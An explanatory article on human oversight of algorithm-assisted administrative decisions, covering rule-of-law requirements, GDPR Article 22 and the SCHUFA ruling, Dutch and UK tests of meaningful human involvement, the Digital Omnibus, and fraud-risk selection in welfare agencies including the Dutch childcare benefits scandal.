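# Human oversight of semi-automated administrative decisions and the rule of law

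## What a semi-automated decision is and what the rule of law requires of it

In a semi-automated decision, which lawyers also call a hybrid decision, an algorithm selects, scores or recommends and a person formally decides. Welfare agencies use algorithms in this way to pick out claims for investigation, police forces use them to rank people or places by risk, and online platforms use them to find posts that may break their rules. The reviewer is the official or moderator who receives the output and decides what to do with it. Human oversight is a wider term for all the measures by which people supervise an automated system and can correct, disregard or stop it.

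The rule of law is the principle that those who hold power over others must act under law and answer to independent courts. It developed around human decision-makers, who hear people, weigh facts, give reasons and answer for the result. When software does part of that work, an official's signature on the decision no longer proves that a person did the rest.

### One claim in six steps

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Social Insurance Bank, the Dutch agency responsible for child benefit, handled claims in the mid-2010s. Each claim went through six steps.

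1. Data. The municipality registers a birth, and the child's details go from the public records database to the Bank. The parents only check an application that the Bank's computers have already filled in.
2. Selection. Software sorts the claims. In 2014 it settled 77% of them without an official. The rest went to staff, either because the system had tagged the claim as a possible fraud risk or because the family's situation crossed a border and the database held too little information.
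3. Score or recommendation. The official receives some output along with the file. It may be no more than the fraud tag. In other agencies it is a proposed decision or a risk score, a number or category estimating how likely a case is to show some outcome, such as fraud.
4. Human decision. The official grants, refuses or investigates. A decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation is an override.
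5. Notice. The parents learn the result, though not always. When the child turns 6 or 12 the amount changes, and they receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it.
6. Challenge. The parents can object to the agency and then go to court.

Legal argument tends to concentrate on the human decision, because that is where a person signs, but the official making it relies on the results of earlier steps. The official receives a wrong entry in the records as fact and never sees a claim that the selection rule passed over. The Bank's decision then goes to another public body, whose computers use it to prepare a means-tested supplement, so any errors in the decision carry over into that body's data.

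### What the person does

Human involvement in a semi-automated decision can take very different forms. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that Florida's benefits software recommends who is eligible and for how much, and eligibility workers finalise the result, so a person approves each output. How much that approval adds depends on whether the person examines the output. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes Dutch student-grant officers who, by the early 1980s, were still formally responsible for assessing every application but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Approving recommendations without examining them is usually called rubber-stamping.

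The Dutch child-benefit official instead handles exceptions, as do Dutch tax inspectors. According to Zouridis and colleagues, computers settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and fraud-risk rules set aside the remainder, roughly a million, for staff. This arrangement directs human attention to where someone expects it to matter. Its weakness is that software selects the exceptions, so a mistake in an ordinary-looking claim passes without human review.

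Other staff supervise the system as a whole. They test samples, watch error rates, adjust the rules and can switch it off, but they do not decide individual claims. In some systems a person looks at a case only on appeal. Since 1990, for example, Dutch speeding fines have typically begun with a roadside camera and ended with a letter that a collection agency's computers produce. Police staff enter data along the way, but nobody judges the case unless the driver appeals to the public prosecutor, and few drivers do.

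A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it, even if official records suggest otherwise. Supervision from above and review on appeal don't change that. Involvement is meaningful when the person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome before it takes effect. By that test, the student-grant officers probably weren't meaningfully involved either, although every application went through them. The distinction matters in Europe because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. If a statute requires only "a human in the loop", the agency can choose whichever role is cheapest. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) proposes that lawmakers first make the person's role clear, and then regulate person and machine together as a hybrid system, with railways, nuclear reactors and medical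 devices as models.

### What kind of algorithm

The technology also affects what a reviewer can usefully check. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types of system by their effect on public values such as accountability. For most semi-automated decisions, a coarser division into rules, scores and language models is enough.

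In a rule-based system, programmers write the law into code as if/then instructions. The typical error is mistranslating the law. American food-stamp law, for instance, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of support but made six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. Citron pointed out that a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. An expert with access to the code can in principle find such an error by comparing the code with the statute, although thousands of interacting rules may be too many for anyone to follow.

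A statistical score is based on patterns in past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that gives each factor a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Auditors can read these weights, but even experts cannot follow the learned logic of more complex models, such as deep neural networks, and have to test how the models behave. With both kinds of model, the score reflects how often an outcome occurred among people with similar records. It does not establish that the family being assessed did anything. The reviewer has no statute to compare the score with and has to judge how much weight to give it.

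An agency can use a language model to summarise a file or draft a decision. The text will read fluently, and a reviewer will not notice what it omits without going back to the file. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the reasons a language model gives may not match the actual basis of its output, and that their persuasive wording may increase automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. New York City offered business owners a chatbot, MyCity, as a guide to local rules, but it wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city had built it on outside companies' models without testing it enough on local law. An agency that uses an outside company's model does not control the model's training data or design.

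### What the rule of law requires

*The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) gives the most convenient European statement of the requirements. It comes from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which appended a first version to a 2011 report, adopted the checklist in 2016 and updated it in December 2025. The Commission updated it partly because new technology had begun to affect what it calls basic premises of the rule of law, including the accountability of individual human decision-makers. The checklist is a guide to overall assessment and does not bind states, but the European Court of Human Rights has used the 2016 version as a point of reference in its judgments. American lawyers cover much of the same ground through due process, the procedural protections a person has before and after an adverse decision: notice, a hearing, reasons and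 review. Together, the two traditions yield nine requirements that bear on semi-automated decisions.

*Legality* means that an authority acts only within the powers that law gives it. The Venice Commission adds that law must regulate any use of AI by public authorities. Colorado's benefits software breached legality when it violated federal and state law by applying income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. *Foreseeability* means that people can tell from published and reasonably precise rules how the law will treat them. The same software included a question about whether food-stamp applicants were beggars, which in Citron's view arguably amounted to a new rule made without public rulemaking.

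*Non-arbitrariness* requires that a decision rest on the relevant facts and the applicable rule, not on accident or whim. Errors in the data matching behind the American "No Fly" list reportedly mislabelled about 1,500 air travellers a week as terrorists. *Genuine use of discretion* requires officials to judge the individual case where the law lets them choose the outcome. A caseworker who refuses every claim above a certain risk score replaces that judgement with a threshold the legislature never set. *Equality* requires that like cases be treated alike and that protected groups not be disadvantaged without justification. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that looks neutral but may exclude women who took maternity leave, because it refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment.

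The *right to be heard* means that people learn what an authority holds against them and can answer it. An American database for tracing parents who owe child support misidentified people, and some of them lost part of their wages before they received any notice. *Reasons* must connect the outcome to the facts and the rule in terms the person can understand. A letter stating only that a claim "scored high for risk" gives the claimant nothing to rebut. *Independent review* means that a court or tribunal outside the agency can examine the decision. Automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so a reviewing judge had little to examine. Finally, each decision needs an *answerable decision-maker*, a person or body that has to account for the result. This requirement is not met when the official blames the score, the agency blames the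 company that built the tool, and the company blames the official who signed.

These requirements can conflict. Fixed rules that apply identically to everyone support foreseeability and equality, but discretion and the right to be heard require room for exceptions. Under the old Dutch procedure for speeding fines, for example, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing. The 1990 reform set a fixed fine for each level of speeding, which made treatment uniform but meant that a good excuse could no longer reduce the fine.

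### Where discretion went

The trade-off is easier to judge against the system that automation replaced. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Dutch student grants once worked this way, and Bovens and Zouridis did not idealize that system. Officials sometimes awarded a young woman less than a young man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

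Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers changed such offices. In what they call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still deal with cases, but through fixed electronic forms and decision trees that leave them little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases, and staff design the software, manage production, or answer questions and objections. Student grants moved from the older pattern to the screen-level one between the mid-1960s and 1986, and were moving to the system-level one by the late 1990s. Bovens and Zouridis saw gains for legality, because software is not influenced by what an official might see through the window, such as who came by car. They also cited research in comparable agencies that found better legal quality where expert systems fully supported the decisions.

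Discretion had moved to the designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who decide what a vague statutory term will mean in code. When the student-finance agency encoded the rules on travel expenses, it applied one reading of them to every student, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A coding mistake affects everyone the code applies to, whereas a biased front-line officer harms only the people whose cases he or she handles. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice the pattern. By 2020, Zouridis and colleagues had added data analysts to the group with hidden discretion, because analysts decide which kinds of case count as risky.

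Later research qualifies this account. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose study the 2020 chapter discusses, found that front-line staff in highly automated agencies kept some freedom to interpret and choose. Automation had hidden this discretion, for example in how officials entered information to get the result they wanted. The thesis is also limited to large "decision factories" that apply detailed, if/then legislation to thousands of similar cases. It is not a general claim about policing, teaching or social work.

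### Citron's technological due process

If discretion is now built into the code, procedures that protect people only in individual cases will miss part of it. Citron addressed this problem in 2008. Under American administrative law, an agency owed people notice and a hearing when it decided their individual cases, and it usually had to publish a proposal and take public comments when it made a general rule. She argued that benefits software makes rules and decides cases at once, because programmers change rules as they encode them and the program then applies the changed rules to individuals, without the safeguards of either procedure.

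Colorado was her main case. From its launch in September 2004, the state's system issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions on eligibility and benefit amounts. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.93% before the launch to 7.42% a year later, compared with 5.48% nationally. Auditors and consultants traced many of the mistakes to wrongly encoded rules, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused all of them.

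Citron doubted that hearings could repair such failures, because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert witness could weaken that presumption by explaining how the system reached its result, but constitutional doctrine makes it hard to obtain one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, courts weigh the benefit of an extra procedure against its cost. Deciphering a computer system is very expensive for one claimant's hearing. The same fault may have produced thousands of other wrong decisions, but the test has no good way to count the benefit to those claimants.

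Her answer, technological due process, combined stronger protections for notice and hearings with quality control of the software. She argued that agencies should open the source code to public inspection, with possible exceptions for security systems such as the "No Fly" list. Independent policy experts should write test cases with known correct outcomes, and the agency should run them before launch, during implementation and after every policy change. Review boards should let affected groups comment on design and testing. She also argued that agencies should consider not automating policies that have never gone through public rulemaking.

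The testing proposal suits rule-based systems best, because the tester can usually determine the right answer from the statute. A risk score has no correct answer in an individual case, so a tester can only measure how often scores are right across many cases. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the proposal to scores. They argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions based on a wrong score.

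### Why compare welfare, policing and content moderation

Benefit agencies supplied most of these early examples, but the same arrangement now operates wherever institutions decide on basic rights at high volume. A welfare decision can remove a household's income, a police decision can lead to a search or an arrest, and a moderation decision can silence a speaker. High volume encourages institutions to automate, and it also limits how long a reviewer can spend on each case. Umeå University's *HYDE* project ("Human agency and the rule of law in semi-automated decision-making systems") combines law and informatics. It studies these three fields together because they affect fundamental rights and policymakers want them to be faster and more digital. According to Strömgren's *New project will analyse human and artificial decision making*, the Swedish Research Council gave the project 5.8 million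 kronor over four years.

Three of its members, Therese Enarsson, Lena Enqvist and Markus Naarttijärvi, argued in a related 2021 article, *Approaching the Human in the Loop*, that institutions in all three fields have legal and practical reasons to keep a person in the process. They added that what the law requires of that person depends on the setting, so the principles need separate analysis in each. Benefit law often consists of detailed conditions that are easy to translate into code, whereas police officers still use powers that call for judgement on the spot, even where software influences where they go. Content moderators mostly apply a private company's rules, though the Venice Commission holds that the rule of law must also extend to private actors whose power resembles that of a state.

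## When the law treats a decision as automated although a person took part

European data protection law puts special limits on decisions that software takes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the limits for welfare agencies, platforms and most other organisations, and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law on personal data in criminal justice, sets them for police forces and prosecutors. Neither article applies once a person plays a real part in the decision. Agencies therefore have a reason to put someone into the process, and courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do for the decision not to count as automated.

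### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so it binds an agency even if nobody invokes the right.

The GDPR does not define *decision*. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) interpreted the term broadly in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion on software that selects tax returns for checking. It counts any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual as a decision, even if Dutch administrative law would not recognise it as one. Such choices often rest on *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A tax office is profiling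 if it selects every return above a certain amount because large amounts tend to go with errors, but not if it selects them because a statutory rate starts at that amount. Profiling also affects the people it doesn't flag. When a system marks 1% of applications as risky, it gives the other 99% a low-risk profile.

A *legal effect* is a change in someone's legal position, such as a fine or a tax assessment. It is harder to say when a merely practical effect is *similarly significant*. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities look for a serious effect on a person's circumstances or choices, a lasting effect, or exclusion and discrimination. According to the Dutch authority, a routine check does not normally qualify, and neither does a higher chance that the agency will find a mistake that costs the person money. The authority says that an unannounced home visit may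 qualify if it follows automatically from a risk score, as may a risk label that the agency shares with other authorities or that leads to checks on the same person year after year. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found significant effects on drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber, because automated profiling influenced how much work they got or produced accusations that could lead to the loss of their taxi licence.

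Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. Public bodies usually rely on a law. The Dutch legislature let administrative bodies automate decisions that do not rest on profiling, such as child benefit awards, but left each body to devise its own safeguards. The Dutch authority considered leaving the safeguards to each body invalid, because a body cannot write the rules that are meant to bind it. In its view, the general statute on administrative procedure can often fill the gap, but the body has to check this in advance for each process.

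An organisation that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The EU Court expects a law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same three safeguards. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

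Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive also requires member states to prohibit decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affect them. Only a law can create an exception, so contract and consent are not enough. The only safeguard that this law must always include is human intervention. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

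### A person in name only

Under the 2018 guidelines, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if an employee's only part in it was to press a key. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, takes the guidelines as its starting point and quotes their warning that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement".

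Outsiders have difficulty enforcing the rule because the agency itself first judges whether its reviewers meet that standard. If it concludes that they do, it does not have to tell people that Article 22 applies, and they have little reason to suspect that it might. The question may come up only in litigation. In another of the April 2023 cases, about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, the Amsterdam court noted that Uber had not shown what its reviewing staff knew or were qualified to do, and treated their contribution as hardly more than symbolic.

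A second weakness is that Article 22's protection is all or nothing. If an official gives a risk score heavy weight but still thinks about the case, the decision falls outside Article 22 altogether. The claimant then has to rely on the rest of the GDPR, on ordinary administrative law and, for some systems, on the oversight duties and right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the internet policy scholar Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp automated decisions. His three cases were self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. The moderators he described were badly paid and had a few seconds for each post. Wagner argued that the law tends to regulate either the human or the machine, and so misses systems in which a person is formally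 responsible but has little control.

His criteria for real agency include a person's time, qualifications, access to information, support, liability and authority to change the outcome. Most of these are working conditions that an auditor can check from rosters, training records and screen designs, without establishing what a reviewer was thinking. But he gives no thresholds or weights, so a court cannot tell from the criteria how to treat a well-trained reviewer who has no time.

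### Where in the chain the decision sits

Wagner's criteria concern the person at the end of the process. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that this may be the wrong stage to examine, because many processes have several stages, some automated and some manual. They identified five complications that such processes create for Article 22.

An agency may give most people proper human review and still handle a subgroup by software alone. It may be unclear which stage is "the decision". A stage may have serious effects on some people and none on others, and it is then unclear whether potential effects count or only actual ones. An early automated stage may rule out outcomes before a person is involved. For example, a recruiter who chooses carefully from a software-generated shortlist of twenty never considers the applicants the software left out.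 Focusing on the last step can also distract from the earlier steps that shaped it. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could derive clear and consistent rules from these complications.

The EU Court of Justice addressed the second complication in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act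 against SCHUFA. OQ challenged that refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that a "decision" under Article 22(1) can include the calculation of a score. The calculation was profiling, and no person took part in it. In holding that the effect was significant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank would refuse a consumer's loan application in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

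The court also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal were a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant none of the Article 22 safeguards. The bank would owe them but could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The applicant would therefore have no recourse to either company over the score, the part of the process that mattered most.

Under the judgment, national law can still authorise credit scores if it contains suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether the German provision was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for it to decide. The Court of Justice also did not define "strongly". Near-automatic refusal was enough, but the Court gave no percentage and did not settle the case of a lender who weighs the score against other evidence. Because the test depends on how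 the lender uses the score, the same score can be an automated decision at one bank and mere information at another, and the bureau may not know which.

### Agencies that score their own cases

SCHUFA involved two organisations. When a welfare agency or tax office scores its own cases, the claimant can demand both the safeguards and the explanation from one body, so the gap in protection that worried the Court does not arise in the same way. An agency could therefore argue that its internal score is only preparatory and that only the official's decision counts.

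That would be a poor defence, because the Court's broad notion of a decision does not depend on who produces the score, and its concern about circumvention applies within an organisation too. Even if only the official's decision counts, an official who nearly always follows the score without examining the case has probably taken a solely automated decision. The Dutch government treated the ruling as relevant beyond credit bureaus. In a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch Senate, it accepted that a process can be automated under the ruling even if a person takes the final decision, and it described the data protection authority's opinion as an application of SCHUFA to Dutch public bodies.

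That opinion handles the multi-stage problem by treating each automated choice with its own consequences as a separate decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied this approach to income tax, where selection rules flag some returns for staff to review. The computer issues the assessment alone if a return is not flagged. This assessment has a legal effect, but it is based on figures from the taxpayer, an employer or a bank, so the profiling has not influenced the amount, and Dutch law permits the automation. If a return is flagged, an official checks whether the assumption behind the rule holds in that case. For example, if the rule flags first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, the official checks whether this homeowner made one. With this check, Article 22 does not apply to the assessment. The flag may still have significant effects of its own, for instance if it triggers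 another flag the next year, and these need separate analysis.

On this view, a person must be involved after the automated choice and before its consequences. An official who enters the application data beforehand does not count, and neither does one who becomes available only after the consequences have taken effect. The authority sets five conditions under which agencies may select cases by risk without a specific statute: they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand, they repeat that check periodically, consequences follow only after meaningful human involvement, the selection has no other significant effects, and the person selected can find out about it. Ministers repeated the main points in an answer to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2025), and added that officials may use such a selection only to judge whether to take steps such as asking questions or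 collecting information.

The tax office (Belastingdienst) could not readily show that it met these conditions. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), which analyses the office's answers to a questionnaire, it used more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The office reported human involvement for more than three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and did not know about the rest. These figures show only whether a person took part. The authority told the office to find out whether the involvement was meaningful and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. In its response, the office listed among the serious concerns that such involvement was sometimes absent or that it had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

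### The Dutch and British tests of involvement

The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, after the consultation in March. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance is organised around people, technology, process and governance, and recommends monitoring that includes override rates. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), describes the guidance as practical help and says it does not settle what counts as a decision or a significant effect.

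The August letter to the tax office drew on the final guidance and set out what human involvement requires. Reviewers must have all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the person concerned can add, and must be able to take individual circumstances into account. They need training and at least a broad understanding of how the tool selected the case. They must be able to go against the algorithm and actually do so when necessary. If time pressure or an unclear system gets in the way, the decision may still count as solely automated. The 2024 opinion had required officials to know precisely how the selection rule worked, a stricter standard that few could have met for a complex statistical model.

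In its consultation paper, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observed that a risk score shown in red can suggest fraud where there is none, and that a score of 0.5 means little if the screen does not show what it is based on. It described an employee who sees that an alert concerns the wrong person but has never learned how to correct the system. It suggested mixing randomly chosen cases with the flagged ones so that reviewers cannot assume every file is suspicious. It set no minimum time per case, because the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision.

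The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, which Britain had inherited from its EU membership. It put Articles 22A to 22D into the UK version of the GDPR and sections 50A to 50D into the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which governs data in policing. Both sets of rules took effect on 5 February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the result. That brings British law close to the SCHUFA reasoning, since heavy reliance on a score now counts against a claim of human involvement. Such reliance is only one factor, however, and the Act does not define "meaningful".

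The Secretary of State can fill that gap by specifying in regulations, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament, whether a described type of case counts as having meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could make the law much clearer, but they could also let a government declare that its own departments' procedures pass the test.

When human involvement falls short, the decision is unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies. The larger change in Britain is that an organisation may generally take significant decisions by software alone if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply mainly to sensitive data, for which the organisation needs explicit consent or a legal basis of the kind Article 22B sets out. The police may even withhold the safeguards when necessary for reasons such as protecting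 an investigation, as long as they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A person then reviews the decision only after it is made, whereas the Dutch authority would want a person involved before it takes effect.

The 2025 Act sets a much lower threshold for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore fall outside this definition even if the reviewer never used that opportunity.

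The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has begun to explain the new rules in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It issued this guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026, and the guidance was still a draft in June. One section explains what makes a decision "solely" automated. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, but it does not cover police or intelligence data.

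### Sixty files an hour

Suppose a benefits official with a day's training clears 60 flagged files an hour, or 420 in a seven-hour day. Each file opens with a red risk score and three factors that raised it. Below them are two buttons, one to confirm the flag and one to dismiss it, and the official may choose either.

The official has formal authority, which is enough for the intelligence-services test but not for the others. On the Dutch criteria, the outcome depends largely on what the official has to check. A minute may be enough to see that a misplaced comma turned a small payment into a large one, or to compare declared income with an employer's figure, but not to judge whether two people at one address live as a couple, particularly if the official cannot contact them. In such cases the official has neither the time nor the information to make their own judgement, and a Dutch court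 or regulator would probably treat the decision as solely automated. Cutting the pace to ten files an hour would help only if the official could also see more than the algorithm's data.

If the agency's records show that officials confirm nearly every flag, the agency draws strongly on the score in the SCHUFA sense. Such high agreement is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping, because careful officials would also often agree with an accurate tool. Here, though, the officials' pace makes careful examination implausible.

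Even a decision made without meaningful human involvement is restricted only if its effect is serious enough, so the legal result depends on what the "confirm" button does. The table assumes that the official's review is nominal and that the flag is based on profiling.

| What "confirm" does | Dutch authority's reading of EU law | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a letter asking for payslips | Normally no significant effect, so Article 22 does not prohibit it | Probably not a significant decision, so the safeguards do not apply |
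| Sends an inspector on an unannounced home visit | Unlawful without a specific statute | Lawful with safeguards if the visit counts as a significant effect |
| Suspends the benefit | Unlawful without a specific statute | Lawful with safeguards, and subject to extra conditions if the decision uses health data |

The bottom row has the odd consequence in Britain that a claimant whose file received one minute of attention gains specific rights to information, representations and human intervention only if the law regards that minute as meaningless. The agency is the first to assess whether the review was meaningful, and it avoids the duties that come with those rights by describing its reviewers as effective.

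### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may also change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them in the three situations that are now exceptions. It would also have allowed automation to count as "necessary" for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. The second change would have made little difference to public agencies, which rely on statutes. Lenders, employers and platforms stood to gain more, because they could have used the contract exception even if they had staff able to make the decision.

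Member states resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. Their governments negotiate in the Council of the European Union, whose first compromise text was the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes, and *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org, described the same deletion.

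The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers coded data, excessive access requests, scientific research and breach reporting, but mentions no change to Article 22. The summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, doesn't mention one either. This is consistent with the February deletion having survived, but does not prove it. One change that Lewis Silkin describes could affect scoring indirectly, because coded data might no longer be personal data when held by an independent recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But a contractor that scores coded files on an agency's behalf would still be handling personal data, so an agency could not avoid Article 22 simply by hiring one.

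The European Parliament's committees for industry and for civil liberties share responsibility for the proposal, according to Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party leaned towards looser digital rules, while centre-left members wanted to keep the existing ones. Parliament, the Council and the Commission still have to negotiate a final text, and the present Article 22 remains in force until they adopt one.

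## How algorithms choose which welfare cases officials examine

Welfare agencies pay far more claims than they can check, and many use software to choose which ones staff examine. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software calculated the alleged debts, whereas the tools in this section only determine which files officials open. The tools still have a great deal of influence, because officials can correct mistakes only in the files they open.

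### From past investigations to a caseload

To build a model that predicts fraud or error, developers take claims that officials have already investigated, label each one by its result, and run a program that finds patterns separating the wrong claims from the correct ones. The model then gives every new claim a score. The agency ranks claims by score and sends those above a threshold to staff. The threshold depends partly on how many staff the agency has. A lower threshold catches more errors, but it also creates more work and more false positives, which are correct claims that the model flags.

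Amsterdam built a model of this kind, Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later tested it with the city's help. According to the newsroom's report, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model scored each application on 15 characteristics and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator. The city had trained it on past investigations, so it reproduced caseworkers' judgments of what was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreigners, the model could also flag foreigners too often.

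The old cases used for training were also unrepresentative. More than half of them carried the label, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries in their ordinary work. A threshold that suits the training cases is likely to flag too many beneficiaries. Training on randomly chosen claims would avoid much of this problem, but the agency would first have to investigate many people it had no reason to suspect.

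### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an agency pays 1,000,000 claims and 2% of them are wrong. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the outcome being sought. The agency's model flags 80% of the wrong claims and clears 90% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct claims | 98,000 | 882,000 | 980,000 |
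| Total | 114,000 | 886,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 114,000 flags are right, or about 14%. The model is still useful, since a random check would find an error only 2% of the time. But correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so the tenth of correct claims that the model flags far outnumber the four fifths of wrong claims that it catches. For half of the flags to be right, the model would have to clear 98.4% of correct claims while still catching 80% of the errors. If 20% of claims were wrong, about two thirds of the same model's flags would be right. A model's accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate, which here is the share of all claims that are wrong.

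Even if reviewers cleared all 98,000 false flags, they would never see the 4,000 errors that the model missed, some of which may be underpayments. The agency can estimate how many errors the model misses only by checking unflagged claims, and errors are so rare there that a random sample of 1,000 would contain four or five. If the agency retrains the model only on cases that reviewers saw, the training data will still lack the kinds of error that the model misses.

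Even if officials later clear a wrongly flagged claimant, the claimant has already been through an investigation. In Amsterdam, investigators could ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. Britain runs Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the claimant has two weeks to send in evidence, risks a suspension of payments if the evidence is late, and then has a telephone interview.

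Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through such a review and concluded that their accounts raised significant questions about fair process. In Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, Meers describes weeks of stress and the threat of losing income, mostly for people who turn out to have received the right amount. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a Danish claimant who compared being investigated for fraud to having a gun pointed at them. Interviews like these show how heavy the burden can be, but not how many people experience it that way.

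### What the reviewers knew

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials reviewed the flagged cases, but their review protected almost nobody. The benefit covered up to 96% of a low-income family's childcare costs. The state paid it in advance and calculated the final amount afterwards, so a family that lost its entitlement could owe tens of thousands of euros. In 2013 the tax authorities, which administered the benefit, introduced a self-learning "risk classification model" to score applications and renewals.

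Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the process from official documents. The model selected parents partly because they did not have Dutch nationality. Their payments were suspended immediately, and an official then investigated. The official knew the model had given the family a high score but could not see the information behind it and so could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. Parents who asked what was wrong or what evidence was missing often got no answer.

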